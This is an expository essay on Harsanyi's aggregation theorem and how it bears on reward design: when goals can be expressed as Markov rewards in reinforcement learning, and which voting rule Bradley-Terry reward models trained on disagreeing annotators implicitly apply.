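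The forum post suggests agreeing on some way to normalise everyone's utility before adding, and an obvious one is to give each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. Suppose Cara does this, with equal weights, and can pay for one improvement. She can send Ann to Bangkok instead of Amsterdam, a gain of 0.75, or Ben to Cardiff instead of Bangkok, a gain of 0.9, so she chooses Ben. Then Rome is added to the list. Ben would be indifferent between Cardiff and an even chance of Rome or Amsterdam, so Cardiff falls to 0.5 on his new scale and Bangkok to 0.05. His gain is now 0.45, so Cara chooses Ann, even if she cannot afford to send anyone to Rome.

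Harsanyi's answer was to imagine an observer with an equal chance of being anyone in the group, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. Each person then gets the same weight. But the observer has to decide whether she would rather be Ann in Bangkok or Ben in Cardiff, and that is the comparison between people that we need to set the weights. Harsanyi thought people do make such comparisons. He also argued that anyone who meets his conditions must act as if she made them, just as someone who bets consistently must act as if she assigned probabilities.

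If we can say who is better off than whom, we can add a principle of impartiality, under which swapping two people's levels of well-being leaves the outcome equally good. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that this principle and Harsanyi's conditions together put everyone on one utility scale, apart from constants that don't affect the ranking.

Dana can find her weights by answering questions. In Keeney and Raiffa's method, the weight on price is the probability p at which she would be indifferent between a certain flat and a gamble. The certain flat has the best price on her list and the worst size and location. The gamble gives her a flat that is best on everything with probability p, and otherwise one that is worst on everything. Cara's 0.6 had the same meaning. The weight depends on the range of flats as well as on how much Dana cares about money. If the cheapest and most expensive flats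 differ by only £5 a month, price should get almost no weight.

### Utility and welfare

Harsanyi thought his theorem justified utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise people's total well-being. Sen replied that the result was "primarily a representation theorem". Harsanyi had not shown that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities measure how well people's lives go.

Suppose we can measure well-being, and each person ranks gambles by the expected square root of her own well-being. Harsanyi's sum then adds these square roots. If two people each have 5 units of well-being, the sum is about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has none, it is about 3.2. A utilitarian would find these outcomes equally good because total well-being is 10 in both, but Harsanyi's sum ranks the equal one higher.

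In a related argument, Weymark held that whether the formula is linear depends on an arbitrary choice of representation. If we represented the same preferences by the squares of these utilities, the group's ranking would no longer be a plain sum of the numbers assigned to each person.

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer both objections by starting with a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being. They assume she can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying the axioms and Pareto indifference. They prove, under some technical conditions, that well-being must then be a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility for each person, and that anyone else who meets Harsanyi's conditions maximises a weighted sum of well-being.

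In the square-root case, the utilitarian cannot satisfy both independence and strong Pareto. She finds giving Ann and Ben 5 units each as good as giving 10 to either one and none to the other. By independence, she must also find it as good as a coin toss for who gets the 10. But Ann and Ben both prefer 5 units for certain to an even chance of 10 or nothing, so by strong Pareto she must prefer the equal split to the toss.

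Someone who accepts Sen's objection can treat this as a reason to reject the assumption. If a utilitarian about outcomes thinks people may reasonably be cautious with their own well-being, she cannot extend her ranking in the way Fleurbaey and Mongin suppose. Their proof also does not establish whether the weights are equal.

Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that the dispute is mostly about words. Calling one box "twice the size" of another could refer to the length of its sides, its surface area or its volume. She thinks "well-being" was similarly vague when the early utilitarians used it, so Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise with lotteries. All sides accept the theorem, so the dispute doesn't affect whether a group's preferences have a utility function.

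### Tossing a coin for the prize

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to one of the premises. Segal's *Randomization and fairness* illustrates the objection with a kidney that only one of two people can have. If Ann gets it, their utilities are (1, 0), and if Ben gets it, they are (0, 1). With equal weights, both outcomes total 1. Tossing a coin gives each person an expected utility of 1/2, so the total is again 1. By this measure, tossing the coin is no better than giving Ann the kidney outright, but many people prefer the coin because it gives Ben what Diamond called a "fair shake".

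That preference violates independence, which implies that if (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, a mixture of them is as good as either. *Fairness and risk attitudes* considers each result of the coin toss. If the coin lands heads, Ann gets the kidney, as she would have without the toss, and if it lands tails, Ben gets it, which is just as good. Anyone who prefers the toss therefore prefers an option that never leads to a better result.

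In 1975, in *Nonlinear Social Welfare Functions*, Harsanyi replied that people who choose for society must also follow the axioms of rational choice. If anything, he thought, they should meet a higher standard than when they choose for themselves. A practical problem also supports his position. Suppose the group maximises the product of Ann's and Ben's expected utilities. Giving the kidney to Ann is worth 0 and tossing the coin is worth 1/4, so the group tosses it. If it lands heads, giving Ann the kidney is still worth 0 and another toss is still worth 1/4. The group will never hand over the kidney unless it takes account of its earlier toss, much as the job-seeker had to remember the offer she gave up.

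But Harsanyi's reply doesn't explain why the toss seems fairer. The other reply is to include fairness in the outcomes. Suppose being passed over without a chance lowers Ben's utility by 0.2. Giving Ann the kidney outright then results in (1, −0.2), a total of 0.8, while the toss still results in a total of 1. The group can therefore prefer the toss without violating any axiom.

*Fairness and risk attitudes* accepts that Diamond's case calls for careful descriptions of outcomes, but questions whether they can always capture the judgment without contradiction. The axioms require the group to rank every lottery over the outcomes. If "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" is an outcome, the group must rank a lottery that yields it with certainty, but no such lottery is possible, because a fair toss might have gone to Ben. This approach also makes the theorem too easy to save, because if we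 may add a penalty to any outcome whenever someone's preferences don't fit, no preferences can count against the sum.

Diamond's objection has little force when the theorem is about criteria. Dana doesn't owe location a fair chance of deciding where she lives.

### Sums without continuity or completeness

The continuity axiom, which Harsanyi called "almost trivial", is one of the reasons the group ends up with a single real number. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, dropped continuity and completeness for both the members and the group. They kept transitivity, independence and strong Pareto, and added a condition for people who cannot compare some options. When the range of options is rich enough, this condition amounts to requiring that if one member cannot compare two options and everyone else finds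 them equally good, the group cannot compare them either.

They prove that if the population is finite, the group's utility is still a sum of the members' utilities. But these utilities are vectors, which the group may rank lexicographically or leave partly unranked. One of their examples is a person who finds fame and love only roughly comparable, and uses money just to break ties. With infinitely many people the sum may not make sense, but if we divide the population into two parts, the group's utility is still the total for one part plus the total for the other.

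A group can sometimes rank two options that one of its members cannot compare. Suppose flat A is one point better than flat B according to one of Ann's utility functions and one point worse according to another, so she cannot compare them. Ben prefers A. If his preference adds five points to each of Ann's differences, the total is (1, −1) + (5, 5) = (6, 4), and the group prefers A. If it adds only half a point, the total is (1.5, −0.5), and the group cannot compare the flats. Danan and colleagues had obtained similar sums for incomplete preferences in 2015, but they still assumed a form of continuity.

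Calling the result a sum can make it sound more restrictive than it is. Suppose Ann and Ben each satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and an option has utility *a* for her and *b* for him. The group's utility could take any of these forms:

| Axiom the group gives up | Group utility | How the group ranks options |
|---|---|---|
| None | a + b | By the total |
| Continuity | (a, 0) + (0, b) = (a, b) | By Ann's utility, with Ben's breaking ties |
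| Completeness | (a, 0) + (0, b) = (a, b) | By Pareto dominance |

All three are sums, and all three satisfy strong Pareto. In the second row, Ann is a dictator in Arrow's sense, and in the third, any disagreement leaves the group without a preference. Only the group in the first row has a utility that is a real number, and only that group has to decide how much a unit of Ann's utility counts relative to a unit of Ben's. The other two don't, because multiplying all of Ann's utilities by 100 leaves their rankings unchanged.

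## Proofs about what a step-by-step reward can express

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, rather than utilities across people as in Harsanyi's theorem. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and designers train the agent to find a policy with a high expected total reward. They often apply a discount factor to later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9.

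Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms guarantee a utility function over whole histories of what the agent sees and does, but they don't guarantee that this function can be split into rewards for single steps.

Suppose Dana has a household robot that works ten hours a day. It can clean one room or cook one meal an hour, and switching between the two jobs takes two hours. Cleaning all day gives (10, 0), meaning ten rooms and no meals. Cooking all day gives (0, 10), and splitting the day evenly gives (4, 4).

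Dana may well want the split day, since it is the only one that gives her both clean rooms and dinner. But no weighted sum selects it, for the same reason that none selected the balanced building design. If the weights add up to 1, the split day scores 4, and at least one of the other two options, cleaning all day or cooking all day, scores 5 or more.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is roughly that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues explain that if this is true, and if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as the computer scientist John McCarthy held, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

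David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the related claim in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Their main argument was that maximising even a simple reward in a rich environment requires many abilities. An agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects might have to learn how tides move pebbles, build tools and persuade people to help. They treated multiple objectives as a special case, because a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

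Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. Methods for lists therefore also work for single rewards, but not the other way round. They objected that weighted sums miss some good compromises, such as Dana's split day. They also argued that an agent with separate rewards can adapt faster. If Dana has guests and meals matter more, a robot that has tracked rooms and meals separately can switch at once to a better policy, while one that has seen only a weighted total has to learn again.

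Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is weaker. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals seek food, water and company, and the value of food relative to water depends on how hungry and thirsty they are. They think this limits any account with a single objective. But a utility function can make the value of food depend on hunger, just as the client's exchange rate between economy and looks varied from one design to another.

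They were also alarmed by the pebble collector, which resembles a well-known thought experiment about an AI that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. But an agent with separate rewards for pebbles and shells would be no safer, because the danger comes from what the designers leave out. The case for separate rewards is that people may find it easier to list what matters than to combine it all into one number.

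The two sides were partly answering different questions. Silver and his co-authors mainly asked what a reward can produce, and Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could produce some abilities, such as knowledge and imitation. The proofs address the mathematical question of what a reward can represent, and they support only part of what Silver and his co-authors claimed.

### A fifth axiom about timing

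If a reward may depend on the whole history, the reward hypothesis is true of anyone who satisfies the four axioms. Bowling and colleagues point out that the designer can set each step's reward to the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But calculating them may require a complete memory of the past, so researchers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

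For a Markov reward to exist, preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom. It requires that putting the same step t in front of any two histories multiplies the difference in their values by a discount factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

The axiom is easiest to understand when the factor is 1, so that nothing shrinks. Suppose a coin decides whether the robot has a good day or a bad day, and Dana must choose which kind of day would start with an extra hour of charging. The chance of the extra hour is one half either way, so the axiom requires her to be indifferent, even though adding the hour to the good day would delay something she wants.

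The theorem is that preferences over lotteries on histories satisfy all five axioms if and only if they have a utility function u with

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where h is any history, r(t) is a Markov reward and γ(t) is the discount. The proof is short. Give the empty history a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of step t alone. The difference between h and the empty history is u(h). With t in front of both, the difference is u(t, then h) − r(t), which by the fifth axiom equals γ(t) u(h). Applying the formula again to the rest of the history gives

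r(t₁) + γ(t₁) r(t₂) + γ(t₁) γ(t₂) r(t₃) + …

which is a discounted sum of rewards.

If the discount can be any positive number and the other four axioms hold, we can quickly test whether preferences satisfy the fifth by checking whether putting the same step in front of two histories ever changes which one is better. The fifth axiom is then equivalent to the condition that it never does, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proposed in 2022.

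Suppose Dana's utility for a day is the smaller of two numbers, rooms cleaned and meals cooked, and ignore the time the robot takes to switch jobs. An hour of cleaning gives (1, 0) and an hour of cooking gives (0, 1). Both are worth 0, so she is indifferent between them. But if the robot has already cleaned for an hour, another hour of cleaning brings the total to (2, 0), worth 0, while an hour of cooking brings it to (1, 1), worth 1. The difference in utility between cooking and cleaning has grown from 0 to 1, and multiplying 0 by a discount cannot give 1.

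If Dana ranks lotteries by the expected value of the smaller number, she satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so she has a utility function. It gives the split day a value of 4 and each of the others 0. But she can't write that function as a sum of Markov rewards for the robot's hours.

Having several objectives doesn't in itself break any of the axioms. Bowling and colleagues consider an automated taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If its designer's trade-offs satisfy the five axioms, one Markov reward can represent them.

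In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude that anyone who writes a Markov reward function should ask whether the goal fits all five axioms. Completeness, for instance, excludes goals that involve goods with no common measure, which may include happiness and justice. They also think the independence axiom excludes goals that are sensitive to risk. It does exclude some, but someone who maximises the expected square root of her money is cautious about risk and still satisfies independence.

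### Judging each day or judging the average

The robot could also toss a coin each morning to decide whether to spend the day cleaning or cooking. On average this gives (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both counts. Whether Dana should prefer the coin depends on whether she applies her utility function to the average or to each day separately.

| Policy | Average rooms and meals | Smaller of the two averages | Average of each day's smaller number |
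|---|---|---|---|
| Clean all day | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Cook all day | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Split the day | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) call these two criteria scalarised expected return, f(E[R]), and expected scalarised return, E[f(R)]. Here R is the list of totals and f is the utility function. The two are equal if f is a weighted sum, but can otherwise differ a great deal.

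Each criterion suits different problems. A patient choosing a treatment cares about her own mix of benefits and side effects, not the average over all patients. A commuter choosing how to travel to work may care mostly about the average over many days. If Dana can freeze meals and doesn't mind when the cleaning happens, the average is a sensible measure and the coin is better. If she needs dinner every day, she should judge each day separately and prefer the split day.

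The criterion based on averages breaks the independence axiom. Cleaning all day and cooking all day are each worth 0, so the axiom requires an even chance of either to be worth 0 too, but this criterion makes it worth 5. No reward can represent these values, even one that depends on the whole history, because the expected reward from a coin toss between the two days is always halfway between their expected rewards. Dana can still give each policy a number and choose the policy with the highest, so she has a utility function over policies, although it is not an expected utility.

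If she rewards the robot equally for rooms and meals, it scores 5 whether it cleans all day, cooks all day or tosses the coin. With this weighted sum, the robot can toss the coin without losing any score, but it has no reason to do that instead of cleaning every day.

Goals that constrain an average can also violate both independence and continuity, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small example. Dana's three policies can show the same thing. Suppose she wants as many clean rooms as possible, provided the robot cooks at least four meals a day on average. Cleaning all day fails this condition, so she prefers the split day. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot follows the chosen policy or cooks all day. With the split day, the robot averages 2 clean rooms and 7 meals. With cleaning all day, it averages 5 of each. Both mixtures meet the condition, so she now prefers the one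 with cleaning all day because it gives her more clean rooms. This reversal violates independence.

She also ranks the split day above cooking all day, and cooking all day above cleaning all day. Continuity requires some mix of the split day and cleaning all day to be exactly as good as cooking all day. But any mix with a chance of cleaning all day averages fewer than four meals and fails the condition. Without that chance, the mix is just the split day, which is better than cooking all day.

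Goals like this can also lead someone to change their mind halfway through a plan. Suppose Dana chooses the coin and it lands heads, which means the robot will clean. If she now applies her condition to the rest of that day, cleaning fails it, so she would rather the robot split the day. Bowling and colleagues think this change of mind is much harder to defend than rejecting independence in general. Dana can avoid it by remembering that the condition applies to the average over many days, but then she has to keep in mind what the robot would have done if the coin had landed tails.

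### Which combinations reduce to one reward

Skalse and Abate (2024) give a more general result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They consider an agent with several Markov rewards and a designer who ranks policies using only the expected total of each reward. They prove that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies as the designer does, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. The weights may be negative, and the environment and discount factor must stay the same.

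The result rules out lexicographic priorities, ranking policies by their worst expected total, counting how many targets a policy meets, and maximising one total subject to a minimum for another. The only exceptions are cases where the rule is trivial. For example, if the robot always cooked fewer meals than it cleaned rooms, judging it by the smaller average would just mean counting meals.

The result holds because the expected total of any reward is a linear function of how often, on average, a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The total is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. If a new reward ranks policies only by their totals for rooms and meals, it must give equal totals to any two policies that tie on both. A linear function that depends only on two other linear functions must be a weighted sum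 of them (plus a constant in some cases). Skalse and Abate also have to show that the available policies vary enough for this argument to work.

They compare their result with Harsanyi's theorem, which also derives a weighted sum from a condition about ties. Harsanyi's theorem requires preferences over every possible lottery, while their result requires preferences only over the lotteries an agent can produce by following some policy.

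The requirement to rank *all* policies matters, because a Markov reward can always make one particular policy come out best, provided that policy depends only on the current state and is not random. Suppose the robot can see a clock. Dana can give it a point for each hour in which it does what her favourite split day requires at that time, which is to clean for four hours, switch for two and then cook for four. That day scores 10 points, and a day of cleaning scores 4. But a robot that cooks for the first four hours and cleans for the last four also produces (4, 4), and it scores only 2 points, for the hours spent switching. This reward therefore ranks a day of cleaning, with no dinner, above a day that is just as good as her favourite.

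Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to distinguish better from worse among the policies that training produces. To write a reward that only identifies the best policy, Dana would also have to work out that policy herself first, which defeats much of the purpose of having the robot learn.

Their second theorem is about risk. Suppose one policy earns 5 points for certain and another has an even chance of earning 11 or nothing. The gamble averages 5.5, so an agent that maximises its expected points takes it. A cautious designer might want the agent to maximise the expected square root of its points instead, which is about 2.2 for the safe policy and 1.7 for the gamble. But if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward has totals equal to the square roots of the original ones. In fact,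 two Markov rewards that rank every sequence of steps the same way can differ only in their zero point and unit. Silver and his co-authors' claim about attitudes to risk is therefore false if the reward can depend only on the latest step.

Whether a gamble is worthwhile can depend on how much the agent has already earned. Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If its designer penalises variation in the total heavily enough, the agent should choose the number it did not receive, so that its total is always 1. To do this, it must remember the first reward.

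The theorem covers every sequence of steps, including those that are impossible in a given environment. If the agent can reach each state by only one possible path, each state determines the whole past, and a Markov reward can represent any attitude to risk. Skalse and Abate think this helps little in practice, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the same reward could produce different behaviour elsewhere.

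### How much the agent must remember

Even some simple preferences can't be expressed by a Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a reward can single out a set of acceptable policies, rank policies, or rank sequences of steps. In each case, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples, moved to Dana's home, is a robot that should clean for half the day and cook for the other half, in either order. Suppose it can switch jobs over lunch, and its reward depends only on the time of day and the job. There are two good days (clean then cook, cook then clean) and two bad ones (clean twice, cook twice). Each pair of days includes all four combinations of time and job exactly once, so the two pairs have the same total reward. The good days therefore cannot both have a higher reward than the bad ones.

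Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. It treats the reward for each action in each state as an unknown. Each requirement that one policy beat another is then a linear inequality, and standard methods can solve large sets of these inequalities. They tested the procedure on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In almost every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

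Dana can solve the morning-and-afternoon problem by giving the robot a memory. If the afternoon state includes what the robot did that morning, she can give it a point for doing the other job. The same method works for her original utility function. If the robot keeps a count of rooms and meals, she can give it a point whenever the smaller count goes up. After three rooms and four meals, cleaning another room earns a point, but after four of each, it earns nothing. The day's total then equals the smaller count.

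So whether a Markov reward can represent her preferences depends on what her description of the state includes. The proof that no such reward exists assumed that the robot's latest step was just an hour of cleaning or cooking. If the step also includes the running counts, rewards for single steps can represent her preferences exactly.

This can require a lot of memory. A ten-hour day has only 66 combinations of rooms and meals, but five jobs over a hundred hours have about 97 million combinations of counts, and the robot may need to learn what to do in many of them.

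Running counts are also not enough if Dana judges the robot by averages. After three hours of cleaning, whether the robot should keep cleaning depends on whether it would have cooked if the coin had landed tails, which its counts for that day don't include. Ding and colleagues identify this as a basic obstacle for methods that choose each action from local information. They describe a recent algorithm that usually finds the right policy in small test environments by conditioning on everything that has happened so far, but the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of states.

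Other goals depend on what the agent *could* do. Suppose Dana wants the robot always to be able to get back to its charger, whether or not it goes there. For any one layout of the house, she can list the places from which it can reach the charger and penalise it for going anywhere else. But if she moves the furniture, the list may be wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward for this kind of goal exists in each environment, but no single reward works in all of them unless the goal doesn't really depend on the environment.

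### Objectives with different discount rates

A weighted sum can also fail to be a Markov reward if the objectives have different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two objectives together gives these values:

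| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it puts off work again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose each objective satisfies the four axioms and is consistent over time, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's own preferences. Suppose the combined preferences also meet these conditions, and are indifferent whenever every objective is. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a weighted sum of the objectives' values. Now take two plans for tomorrow that differ only in how much play they provide. From today's point of view,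 the discount factor for play shrinks the difference between them, so the combined discount factor must equal the one for play. By the same argument, two plans that differ only in work show that it must also equal the discount factor for work. So if both objectives have nonzero weight, their discount factors must be equal.

Requiring every objective to use the same discount factor would therefore solve the problem, but it would misrepresent people who differ in how patient they are. Pitis instead adds one parameter per objective to the state, so that the agent can take account of the time that has already passed. Today, the agent values tomorrow's play half as much as today's play, and tomorrow's work nine tenths as much as today's work. If it still uses those weights tomorrow, starting work is worth 2.70 and another day of play followed by work is worth 2.68, so it starts work as planned.

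But play's weight relative to work keeps falling, and after ten days it is less than 0.3 per cent of its original value. That may be acceptable if both objectives belong to one person who wants to stick to a plan. It is harder to accept if a robot serves Ann, who is impatient, and Ben, who is patient, because Ann will soon have almost no influence over it, even though she still cares just as much about each new day when it arrives. Pitis also proposes a way of combining objectives that gives up some consistency over time to treat later generations more fairly.

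## Proofs about reward models trained on people who disagree

Dana could write a reward for her robot because she knew what she wanted. Engineers who train a chatbot have to infer what people want from annotators' recorded comparisons, and the annotators often disagree. Fitting one score to all their choices combines their preferences, much as counting votes does, and we can work out which voting rule it is equivalent to.

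### The voting rule inside a reward model

Suppose annotators compare three answers to the same prompt. Sixty per cent rank them a, b, c, and the other 40 per cent rank them b, c, a. A majority prefers a to each of the others, so a is the Condorcet winner. The majority preferences contain no cycle, so a utility function could represent them.

An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. For example, 40 per cent of annotators prefer b to a and all annotators prefer b to c, so b's Borda score is 0.7. The last column shows the scores from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to data in which annotators compare every pair equally often, with a's score set to 0.

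| Answer | Share preferring it to a | Share preferring it to b | Share preferring it to c | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| b | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| c | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

The Borda scores and the fitted scores both put b first, because everyone prefers b to c but only 60 per cent prefer a to c. The model therefore predicts that 42 per cent of annotators prefer a to b, when 60 per cent do, and training then magnifies this error.

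Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the two rankings always match. Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer answer y to answer z, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), so that the model predicts a share of σ(r(y) − r(z)). At the best fit, a small change to one answer's score cannot reduce the total penalty. For each answer y, this means that the differences

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)

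must add up to zero over all the other answers z. So each answer's average predicted share equals its average actual share, which is its Borda score. In the example, the model predicts that a gets 42 per cent against b and 78 per cent against c, and these average 60 per cent. If we also count each answer as tied with itself, the average predicted share is the same increasing function of the score for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score.

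Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results already contained the equality between predicted and actual averages. The proof assumes unlimited data and allows each answer's score to be set independently of the others.

Small disagreements among annotators can also make a reward model rank the wrong answer first. In an example from *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), answer A narrowly beats both B and C, and B beats C by a wider margin. If 52.5 per cent of annotators prefer A to each rival and 62 per cent prefer B to C, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B first even though most annotators prefer A to B.

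Choosing b in the first example may not be wrong, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 per cent of annotators rank a last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, and that its critics think this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

The influence of c is harder to defend. If annotators had compared only a and b, a would have won with 60 per cent. The Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition, so the order of two answers can depend on which other answers the engineers included.

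### One label for each comparison

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why training on human feedback works well in practice if it can pass over the majority's favourite. They explain that usually only one annotator labels each pair, so the recorded share of annotators who prefer an answer is always 0 or 1. An answer's Borda score then depends only on how many comparisons it wins. They prove that, under this assumption, an unrestricted reward model always ranks a Condorcet winner (an answer that wins all its comparisons) first if the data contain one.

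However, the winner in the data may not be the population's favourite. Suppose a different randomly chosen annotator labels each pair in the first example. The chance that a wins both its comparisons is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. The chance that b wins both is 40 per cent, and in the remaining 24 per cent of cases the labels form a cycle. The theorem guarantees that the model agrees with these labels, but b wins more often than a. A real reward model also learns from many similar prompts. Single labels on a thousand similar prompts are much like a thousand labels on one prompt, so the model probably ranks by Borda count again.

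Xiao and colleagues also propose collecting several labels for each pair and training only on the majority's choice. The model then follows the Copeland rule, ranking answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, a wins two, b wins one and c wins none, so a comes first. If every annotator ranks all the answers and each answer can have its own score, this method respects unanimity and always ranks a Condorcet winner first. But it treats a 51 per cent majority like a unanimous one, so it can favour an answer that nearly half of annotators hate over one that everyone likes.

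### Near-duplicate answers

The Borda count's dependence on other answers is a particular problem for language models, because they can express the same answer in many ways. Suppose the engineers add three paraphrases of a to the first example, and annotators split evenly between any two versions of it. Answer a now scores 0.54, b scores 0.52 and c scores 0.32. The annotators' preferences haven't changed, but a has moved ahead of b because only a fifth of b's comparisons are now easy wins against c, down from half.

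*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) defines a requirement that rules this out. If a new answer is close enough to an existing one, adding it should barely change the scores of the existing answers, and the two near-duplicates should get almost the same score. The standard Bradley-Terry fit doesn't meet it.

The paper's remedy is to weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. The four versions of a then share roughly the weight that a had alone, so the scores stay almost the same. The theorem assumes that people's preferences change gradually as answers become less similar, and someone has to choose the measure of similarity. It would be dangerous to choose a measure that treats "Take this with alcohol" and "Do not take this with alcohol" as near-duplicates because they differ by only two words.

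### When the model reverses a unanimous preference

The Borda count at least respects unanimity. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the first does at least as well against every other alternative and beats the second directly. But engineers cannot give every possible answer its own score, because the reward model also has to score answers nobody has compared. In the simplest design, a language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them.

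Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward of this kind can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The example below shows how this can happen with two features, detail and clarity. It uses preferences from Hollender and Kraiczy's *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026).

| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Value to the 60% who want detail and clarity | Value to the 40% who want brevity |
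|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c, revised | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

We first consider only a, b and c. The majority ranks them a, b, c and the minority ranks them c, b, a, so their Borda scores are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The fitted scores are evenly spaced, about 0.27 apart. Since a and b differ only by one point of detail, detail must have a weight of about 0.27. b has one more point than c in both detail and clarity, but their fitted scores are also about 0.27 apart, so clarity must have a weight of zero.

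The engineers add the revised version of c, which is slightly shorter and clearer, and which both groups prefer to the original. The engineers also add near-copies of a and b with 0.01 less detail, so that each of the three answers has two versions. The weights hardly change, because the new answers are so close to the old ones. The revised version of c scores lower than the original because it has less detail and its extra clarity gets almost no weight.

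Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with any convex penalty that meets mild conditions, as the Bradley-Terry penalty and most common alternatives do. Their published proof uses the wrong weights in one step, but Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the theorem holds once this is corrected.

Hollender and Kraiczy compare the problem to spending a limited budget. When annotators disagree about a pair of answers, scoring one far above the other incurs a large penalty from the annotators who preferred the lower-scored answer. These disagreements limit how large the model's weights can be. Within that limit, comparisons that are common or between very different answers influence the weights most, while a small difference that everyone agrees on may have very little influence.

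Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem remains with two more flexible kinds of reward formula: polynomials of any fixed degree, and small neural networks with one hidden layer and limits on their parameters. Their counterexample for a polynomial of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers, so it grows from 8 answers for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10.

These theorems prove that the failure can happen but don't show that it is common. In the example, the revised answer loses by only about 0.002 points. Ge and colleagues keep the features fixed, whereas engineers often also adjust them during training. Large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously.

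Hollender and Kraiczy answer the last point well by treating principles as the voters. Some developers ask which answer is more helpful, more honest or less harmful, and train on the results. With only a few principles, one answer will often be better on all of them. A reward model that fails unanimity then gives a higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful. This violates Pareto dominance, which any sensible rule for combining criteria should respect.

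Ge and colleagues give one of several ways to restore unanimity. Their method fills the ranking one place at a time, trying answers in order of their majority wins and accepting only those that fit a linear reward and respect unanimous preferences. It must check for unanimity separately because, as they also prove, no linear rule that uses only majority preferences can guarantee it. The method works if each annotator's ranking fits some linear reward.

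Hollender and Kraiczy change the data instead. If the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, an ordinary linear fit respects unanimity under some further assumptions, even for answers outside the data. It can still get the majority's ranking wrong. The differences between real answers aren't spread this evenly, so engineers would have to select or reweight their comparisons.

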